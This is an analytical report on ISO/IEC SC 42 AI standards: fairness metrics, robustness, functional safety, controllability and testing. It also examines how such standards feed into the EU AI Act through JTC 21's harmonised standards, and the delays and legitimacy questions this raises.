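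TR 24027 leaves this choice to the user. It does not define fairness, on the grounds that ideas of fairness vary with culture, generation and politics. It suggests that organisations choose their measures and the largest acceptable difference before testing. Two invented examples about loans show how much the result depends on the measures chosen. In one, the lender chooses demographic parity and equality of opportunity, each within two percentage points. Its final model passes because it accepts 88% of immigrants and 90% of other applicants, and 98% and 99% of the creditworthy people in those groups. It would have failed on predictive equality because, among applicants who are bad risks, it accepts one in ten non-immigrants and no immigrants.

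The other lender chooses only demographic parity. Its model rejects 30% of each group and so counts as unbiased, although it accepts 93% of creditworthy non-immigrants and only 81% of creditworthy immigrants. ISO/IEC warns that this lender could be accused of discrimination, but the report does not rule out its choice.

TS 12791 goes further because it contains requirements. The final draft, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (ISO/IEC, 2024), requires an organisation to set its tolerances before it evaluates the system, express limits on outputs as numbers and justify them, and document why it chose its measures. If the system is less accurate for some groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. An employer that removes gender from the training data must still add applicants' gender, where it can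 be identified, to the records used for checking.

An auditor could therefore object if the employer had never tested the model on women separately or had set its limits after seeing the results, but not merely because the employer had decided in advance, and explained in writing, that a 16-point gap was acceptable.

This freedom is justified because sorting people by age is usually unacceptable in hiring but can be essential in medicine. However, developers usually know roughly how a model behaves before its formal evaluation, so they can choose a measure that it will pass. TS 12791 suggests, but does not require, using several measures to prevent this. Requiring companies to report all four results would add little work, since the same counts produce all of them, and would let outsiders judge the choice of measure.

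The specification covers systems that sort things into classes or predict numbers. According to AI Standards Hub, SC 42 limited it to these systems because most of the experts' contributions to TR 24027 had been about them. The specification passed its second ballot by 28 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions. TR 24368 surveys wider ethical and societal concerns, but as a Technical Report it contains no requirements for an auditor to check.

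### Robustness

A robust neural network keeps working when its inputs change slightly, for instance when a camera lens is dirty. The 24029 series describes several ways to assess this, most importantly statistical and formal methods.

With a statistical method, an engineer disturbs many inputs and counts the network's mistakes. If it makes none on 3,000 randomly disturbed images, the engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such images is below about 0.1%. This is only weak evidence of how the network would perform under other kinds of disturbance, or against an attacker who searches for an image it gets wrong.

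A formal method proves something about every input in a defined set. The engineer might take a picture of a stop sign, define the set of all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 2%, and use mathematical software to prove that the network recognises a stop sign in every one of them. The proof covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but it does not apply to pictures outside the set. Proofs for large networks also require a great deal of computation. ISO/IEC 24029-2 helps the engineer state what to prove and choose a technique, but it does not specify whether 2% is enough.

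Work on ISO/IEC 24029-3, the part on statistical methods, has been slow. Filip reported in October 2024 that the group had cancelled two meetings for lack of contributions and needed more experts. The project moved to a 36-month schedule, with a publication deadline of August 2026. His group still lacked standards on the robustness of AI other than neural networks.

### Functional safety and control

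TR 5469 helps engineers decide whether they can use AI near a safety function, such as the mechanism that stops a factory robot when someone comes too close. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give sufficient assurance. For Class III, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods.

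The report also distinguishes levels of use. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function, like a neural network that detects people and stops the robot. At level B, engineers use AI only to develop the safety function, such as by having it help write the code. The report subdivides both levels by whether the AI can make decisions automatically. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. For example, a program that plans the robot's movements may bring it close to people more often. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that it has no effect on safety.

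An engineer can use the combination to decide how to change a design. If the design relies on a Class III network to stop the robot, the engineer can have the network plan movements instead and use an ordinary light barrier to stop the robot. This changes the use from level A to level C, and the safety of the people nearby no longer depends directly on a network that nobody knows how to verify.

The older standard IEC 61508 already sets numerical targets for functional safety. At the second of its four safety levels, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this for a neural network with 95% confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. Engineers who use AI in safety functions therefore often lack an acceptable way to show that the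 system meets its target.

The joint group with IEC's functional safety committee is writing the TS 22440 series to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples. The European committee JTC 21 takes part in the ballots. In its September 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 expected the committee draft and final ballot within 12 months and publication within 36. The group would then discuss a second edition, which might become a full International Standard.

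TS 8200 deals with controllability, the ability of a person or another system to intervene. The controller must be able to observe the system's state and have a way to take over. For example, if a self-driving car reaches the edge of the area it can handle, its designers have to work out how the driver will learn of this, how long the handover takes, what resources it uses and who controls the car meanwhile. They also have to plan for a driver who does not respond. TS 8200 gives them a framework for answering these questions and checking their answers, but it does not set the number of seconds a driver should have. SC 42 has used the terms in TS 8200 as a basis for ISO/IEC 42105, a planned guidance document on human oversight.

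### Testing

The 42119 series is the closest thing to general instructions for testing AI. SC 42 is developing it with SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software engineering. The September 2025 plan scheduled a formal description of testing concepts for the first 12 months. It allowed up to 36 months for an introduction to the series and for the parts on machine learning systems that do not learn continuously and on systems built from explicit knowledge. Under the plan, coverage of systems that keep learning after release, which are harder to test because they change, was at least five years away.

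Pass marks could still come from committees for particular industries, which know how serious a mistake would be in their field. In a project registered in August, ISO's drone committee will study how to apply existing AI standards to the safety, ethics and assurance of drones (ISO, 2026). But the result will be a Technical Report, so it will not contain requirements either.

### Use cases and sustainability

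The second edition of TR 24030 contains the more than 185 use cases that SC 42 has collected and lists the United Nations development goal relevant to each. Industry and infrastructure account for the most, followed by health. Project groups use these cases as examples, and specialists in other fields can use them to explain their needs to the committee.

The working group on applications is collecting use cases of human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share a task, in a separate report, TR 42109. These might lead to new standards. In its 2025 roadmap, the group planned to propose new projects on teaming within a year and to look for possible projects on AI agents within three years. Its only plan for finding subjects five or more years ahead was also to collect and analyse use cases. This is a reasonable way to learn what people already do with AI, but it is less likely to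 reveal uses that do not exist yet.

Diab told ANSI in 2022 that SC 42 was seeing a continued focus on how AI could help achieve "sustainability and societally beneficial outcomes". The committee's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) claimed direct support for 13 of the 17 UN Sustainable Development Goals. ISO now counts 59 of the committee's standards towards 15 goals, including clean water and life on land. These figures come from classifying documents and do not measure the standards' effects.

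The result, TR 20226, addresses a different question from the one Diab raised. It describes the environmental burden of AI systems themselves, such as resource use, carbon emissions and waste, and suggests metrics. It explicitly leaves out how AI could improve sustainability elsewhere. A company could use it to decide what to measure in a data centre, but it sets no limit on emissions. A joint advisory group of SC 42 and SC 39, JTC 1's subcommittee for sustainability and data centres, is to look at both the burden and the possible benefits.

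### The pace of standards and the pace of AI

SC 42's work on generative AI is mostly unfinished. Work on the amendment that adds generative AI to the vocabulary began in May 2024, a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a record from the German standards body. The enquiry closed in November 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), the record of the European version, gives March 2027 as the publication date, more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

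Other projects on generative AI cover its risks, its applications and the quality of the data it produces. The 2025 roadmap's 12-month plans included data management for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

Delays are common. SC 42 published TS 6254, its specification on explaining AI decisions, in September 2025, although its already revised target was December 2023. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) recorded a nine-month extension, over a British objection, for a classification of AI methods and capabilities that is now due in April 2027. In 2022, Diab said that the growing programme meant doing more with the same resources.

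The widest gap concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the 2025 roadmap, the working group on computational approaches placed a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away, or 2030 at the earliest. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. The roadmap entry is a planning idea, not a forecast, and SC 42 revises its plans every year. But if the group started in 2030 and took the usual three years, its document would appear in 2033, five years after the period in Legg's estimate ends.

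SC 42's preference for horizontal standards implies a belief that general standards outlast particular technologies. Diab made a related point when he told ANSI that a wide range of participants makes a standard "stronger in the long term". The case for general standards is convincing for some of the documents. Demographic parity means the same thing whether a simple classifier or an AI agent selects the applicants, because anyone can count how many men and women are selected. Keeping records and setting limits before a test will also remain good practice.

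The reply works less well for test methods. A chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men makes no yes-or-no decisions that a tester could count. The final draft of TS 12791 has only a short passage on testing generative systems for bias, which recommends existing benchmarks and pairs of prompts that differ only in, for example, the person's gender. An auditor testing such a chatbot would have to decide how many pairs to use, how to score the answers and how large a difference to accept.

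## The EU AI Act as a test of standards as a basis for regulation

Diab's argument about regulation has changed little over the years. In *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, a talk for the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, Diab (2024) called SC 42's work on trustworthiness "key for regulatory landscape" and gave the EU AI Act as his example. He probably made the argument most recently in a podcast with AIQURIS, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The undated episode page, *Scaling AI With Global Standards*, lists adopting AI faster and staying compliant among the subjects discussed. It counts more than 70 countries in SC 42, which suggests the episode was recorded in late 2024 or later.

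Diab explained the argument most fully to ANSI in 2022. He said governments can use SC 42's work when they begin to develop guidance on AI. He argued that horizontal standards, together with a management system standard, "will help ensure that regulatory requirements are addressed" and make compliance cheaper by reducing differences between countries. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a good test of this argument because it gives standards a defined legal role, and international standards are candidates for that role.

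### How a European standard gets its legal effect

The Act bans some uses of AI and places most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that these include software that screens job applications. If Marlow Staffing, the invented recruitment agency, scored applicants in the EU, the Act's essential requirements would oblige it to manage risks, check its data, log what the system does, let people oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify how to measure accuracy or how accurate a hiring model must be.

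European standards are supposed to supply this detail. Hennessy and Mügge describe the process in *European standardization in flux*. The European Commission first negotiates a standardisation request with the standards bodies and interest groups. Its request for AI, finalised in May 2023, covers ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. Once the standards bodies accept the request, the standards are written by JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, which are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Consultants compare the texts with the Act, and if a standard passes, the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, a rule known as the presumption of conformity.

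An authority can rebut the presumption only with evidence. A company that prefers another method has to show that the method is good enough. These standards, called harmonised standards, therefore remain voluntary, but ignoring one is riskier than ignoring an ordinary standard.

### From SC 42 to JTC 21

JTC 21 can use international standards instead of writing everything itself. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and the similar Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC, the European bodies can adopt an international standard with or without changes, and a text can be approved at the European and international levels at the same time. JTC 21 can also write its own standard and borrow parts of an international one. Adoption alone has no legal effect, because the text must still meet the Commission's request, pass the assessment and appear in the Official Journal.

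The agreements do not fit AI neatly because each links one international body with one European body, whereas SC 42 and JTC 21 are both joint committees. This is probably why SC 42's business plan listed the "applicability" of the two agreements as a challenge in 2024. A year later, ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported cooperation on many projects and continuing talks with the ISO and IEC secretariats. SC 42 also has an ad hoc group for cooperation with CEN and CENELEC. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee asked this group in October 2024 whether it should change how it worked or disband and leave decisions to committee ballots. SC 42's 2025 business plan still mentions a group for work with JTC 21.

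By November 2025, SC 42 had published or was developing 82 documents. Hennessy and Mügge found that about 20 of these overlapped with JTC 21's programme and were marked as contributing to harmonised standards. JTC 21 had 40 projects of its own, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. SC 42's work therefore matters a good deal to Europe, but most of its texts have not become the main standards under the Act. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

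| Subject | European text | Written by | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | JTC 21 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | JTC 21 | Before public enquiry, early 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | JTC 21 | Before public enquiry, early 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | JTC 21 | Before public enquiry, early 2026 |
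| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | JTC 21 | Before public enquiry, early 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | JTC 21 | Before public enquiry, early 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | JTC 21 | Before public enquiry, early 2026 |
| How to log events | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | SC 42 | Draft, January 2026 |
| How to evaluate language systems | prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | SC 42 with ISO's language committee | Draft, January 2026 |

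Nannini and colleagues classify the last two as supporting standards. They are well placed to judge, since one of them, Adam Leon Smith, edits SC 42's logging standard. SC 42 supplies methods for recording and measuring, while JTC 21 has written its own standards on the subjects where the Act protects people most directly.

Risk management shows why. SC 42 had already published ISO/IEC 23894, but that standard adapts general advice on how organisations manage risk. The Act needed a different kind of standard because it is a product safety law, concerned with whether a particular system is safe enough to sell or use. Diab drew the same distinction in his ETSI slides, which separate an "organizational approach to risk" from a "product safety approach" and list SC 42 projects for each.

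In July 2025, the chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, argued for EU-specific standards that align with international ones while meeting regional legal requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC. This is compatible with Diab's description of horizontal standards as building blocks. It gives less support to Diab's stronger claim that they help ensure regulatory requirements are addressed, because Europe had to do much of that work itself.

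### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

A standard gives the presumption of conformity only if the Commission has cited it, and the standard it cited for quality management under the Act is EN 18286. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not show that a company complies with the Act. The two standards also have different purposes.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI, within a scope it chooses | A provider's quality management for its high-risk AI systems |
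| Whose risks | The organisation's, and those of individuals, groups and society | Risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| What the law prescribes | Nothing specific to this standard | What the quality management system must contain and what each AI system must achieve |
| What the firm decides | Scope, risk criteria and controls | Methods, test thresholds and, at first, whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
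| Legal effect in the EU | No presumption of conformity | Presumption for the requirements it covers |

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, but its impact assessment also covers individuals, groups and society, as Dhiman notes. Someone who reads only the general clauses on objectives and leadership could easily miss this.

After finding a harm, Marlow has more discretion under ISO/IEC 42001 than under the Act. The standard would allow Marlow to accept the gap between men and women by its own criteria, or to leave the screening system out of the certificate's scope. Marlow cannot exclude a high-risk system from the Act or decide that fundamental rights do not count, and an authority can reject its judgement.

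But the Act, like SC 42's technical standards, does not set a maximum gap. It requires providers to test against thresholds they have defined in advance and to ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

Marlow needs an independent auditor to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. The Act lets Marlow assess its own hiring system, and Marlow benefits from the presumption if it follows EN 18286. A client might reasonably want both the certificate and compliance with the Act. Dhiman recommends keeping one set of controls and evidence for the two, which would let Marlow reuse its training records, test results and logs.

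### Late standards and a postponed law

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. At the start of that year, the quality management standard was the only one of the seven main texts to have completed its public enquiry, in which national bodies and the public comment on a draft. The other six were still confidential working drafts. By then, CEN and CENELEC had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote, aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This was eleven weeks after the rules were originally due to apply, and companies would have needed the standard well before the August date.

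Meanwhile, the EU postponed some of the Act's rules through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026. Rules for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change the obligations themselves for the listed uses, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and took effect in August 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

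The Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for the delay, but they were not the only one, as industry was also pressing for lighter rules. Mulrenan (2026), in *Setting the standards for AI*, reports that the chief executive of Siemens threatened to prioritise investment in the United States and China if the EU did not ease its regulation. Amnesty International objected that the package weakened people's protection, partly because it delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months.

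Diab's argument leaves out this drawback of building law on standards. If companies need a standard to comply, a slow committee can delay the law, and people whom a hiring system treats unfairly have to wait for its protection. SC 42 is not responsible for JTC 21's schedule, but Europe would have had fewer drafts to wait for if SC 42's existing standards had met the Act's requirements.

Standards can also be useful while a law is delayed. Participants at a 2026 AI Standards Hub summit observed that organisations may be concentrating on technical standards while laws such as the AI Act develop, according to White in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. This is a sensible way to prepare, but a company that used only ISO/IEC 42001 would still have to compare its work with EN 18286.

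### How other governments use SC 42's work

In the United States and Singapore, public bodies have used ISO/IEC 42001 without making it law. The American standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, whose four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. A "crosswalk" matches parts of the framework to parts of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the standard's clauses on leadership and context correspond to "govern", so a company that has written an AI policy for ISO/IEC 42001 certification can use it for the framework too. NIST's Elham Tabassi and Microsoft's John Calhoon presented this work in June 2024 at a workshop that Diab opened, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 03 and 04 June*. Singapore has a similar crosswalk between ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify, its framework for testing AI systems.

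Colorado's original AI Act went much further than a crosswalk, which only saves a company paperwork. It included an affirmative defence that recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and that could have defeated a case brought by the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce the law. The state has since replaced the law, so there is little evidence from Colorado of how such a defence works in practice.

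Crosswalks are the better evidence for Diab's claim about costs, since they let companies reuse documents across borders, but he gave ANSI no estimate of the savings. The underlying rules still differ, and Dhiman warns that crosswalks can mislead people into thinking that a law, a voluntary framework and a certifiable standard are interchangeable.

Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case, told Mulrenan that new AI laws have "very substantial inconsistencies", although some common principles are emerging. An international standard can give companies in several countries the same way to measure errors, but the laws will still conflict if one country bans a use of AI and another permits it.

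A World Trade Organization agreement requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2023 the G7 countries asked AI developers to support international technical standards. But countries can reduce fragmentation without SC 42 by copying the EU. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Mulrenan that Peru and Vietnam had based laws on the AI Act. If more countries do the same, JTC 21's standards may become more useful to exporters than SC 42's. Neither the United States nor China has followed the European model, though, so a company that sells in either country as well as in Europe still has a use for neutral international standards.

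### Who should decide questions of rights

The main objection to this use of standards is that it is undemocratic. A committee can settle how to log an event without deciding anything about people's rights, but decisions about bias affect those rights. If JTC 21's standard required equal selection rates for men and women, it would favour one idea of fairness over another. If it left the measure open, companies would choose. In neither case would an elected parliament have made the decision. Hennessy and Mügge argue that the technical expertise of standards bodies does not extend to the ethical question of how much remaining bias is acceptable.

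Companies also have more staff and money for committee work than civil society groups do. Critics of JTC 21 allege that its process lacks transparency and that large technology companies have captured it. Cofone (2026) argues more generally, in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the transparency concern with the Commission in November, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

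Defenders of using standards this way can reply that legislators set the essential requirements and that the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of them. Since 2022, under EU law, only national standards bodies have been allowed to make decisions on standards the Commission requests. The change came after the Commission complained that some multinationals had too many votes, particularly in ETSI. The Commission said it was involved "much more than usual" in the AI standards, with several officials following the discussions.

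This reply is good where the Act is clear. A standard that allowed a hiring system to run without human oversight would contradict the law, and the Commission could reject it. The reply is weaker where the Act sets no limit, as with the gap between men and women, because the Commission has no number to check the standard against.

Once the standards bodies accept a request, the Commission formally has no say over the content. Hennessy and Mügge nevertheless understand from members of JTC 21 that its officials have intervened in both JTC 21 and SC 42 when drafts conflicted with the Act, though they treat this cautiously because it rests on a few confidential interviews. If this is true, it gives more weight to a law passed by an elected legislature, but SC 42 members from outside Europe might ask why the EU should have special influence over an international text. Hennessy and Mügge warn that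 such tactics could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

Another reply is that consumer and trade union bodies take part. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) have liaison status in SC 42, but they cannot vote and their position is less secure than in Europe. EU-recognised groups for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses have a right to join CEN and CENELEC committees, and they receive public funding. Each ISO or IEC committee decides whether to admit such groups, and some committees other than SC 42 have turned down the ETUC. When JTC 21 adopts an international text, these groups may therefore get their guaranteed say only after most of the drafting is done.

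Wider participation would help, but it would not produce agreement on what to accept. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* reports that speakers at an Indian panel on AI standards called deciding "what is good enough" a recurring difficulty. They wanted industry, regulators and others to decide together, and said that standards should complement regulation, not replace it. This suggests that, for AI systems that affect rights, standards committees can define the measures and tests, while legislators or regulators decide which measure applies and how large a difference is unlawful.

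ISO and its national members also charge for most standards, so a rejected job applicant may have to pay to find out what an employer was supposed to check. SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, is free, and Diab's slides point readers to the download. It helps people follow the debate, but it contains definitions, not the tests an employer must carry out. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case mainly about toy safety, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure. The same reasoning should apply to a standard on bias in hiring. Standards bodies rely on sales to fund their work, so governments that want free access to the standards behind their laws will probably have to help pay for it.
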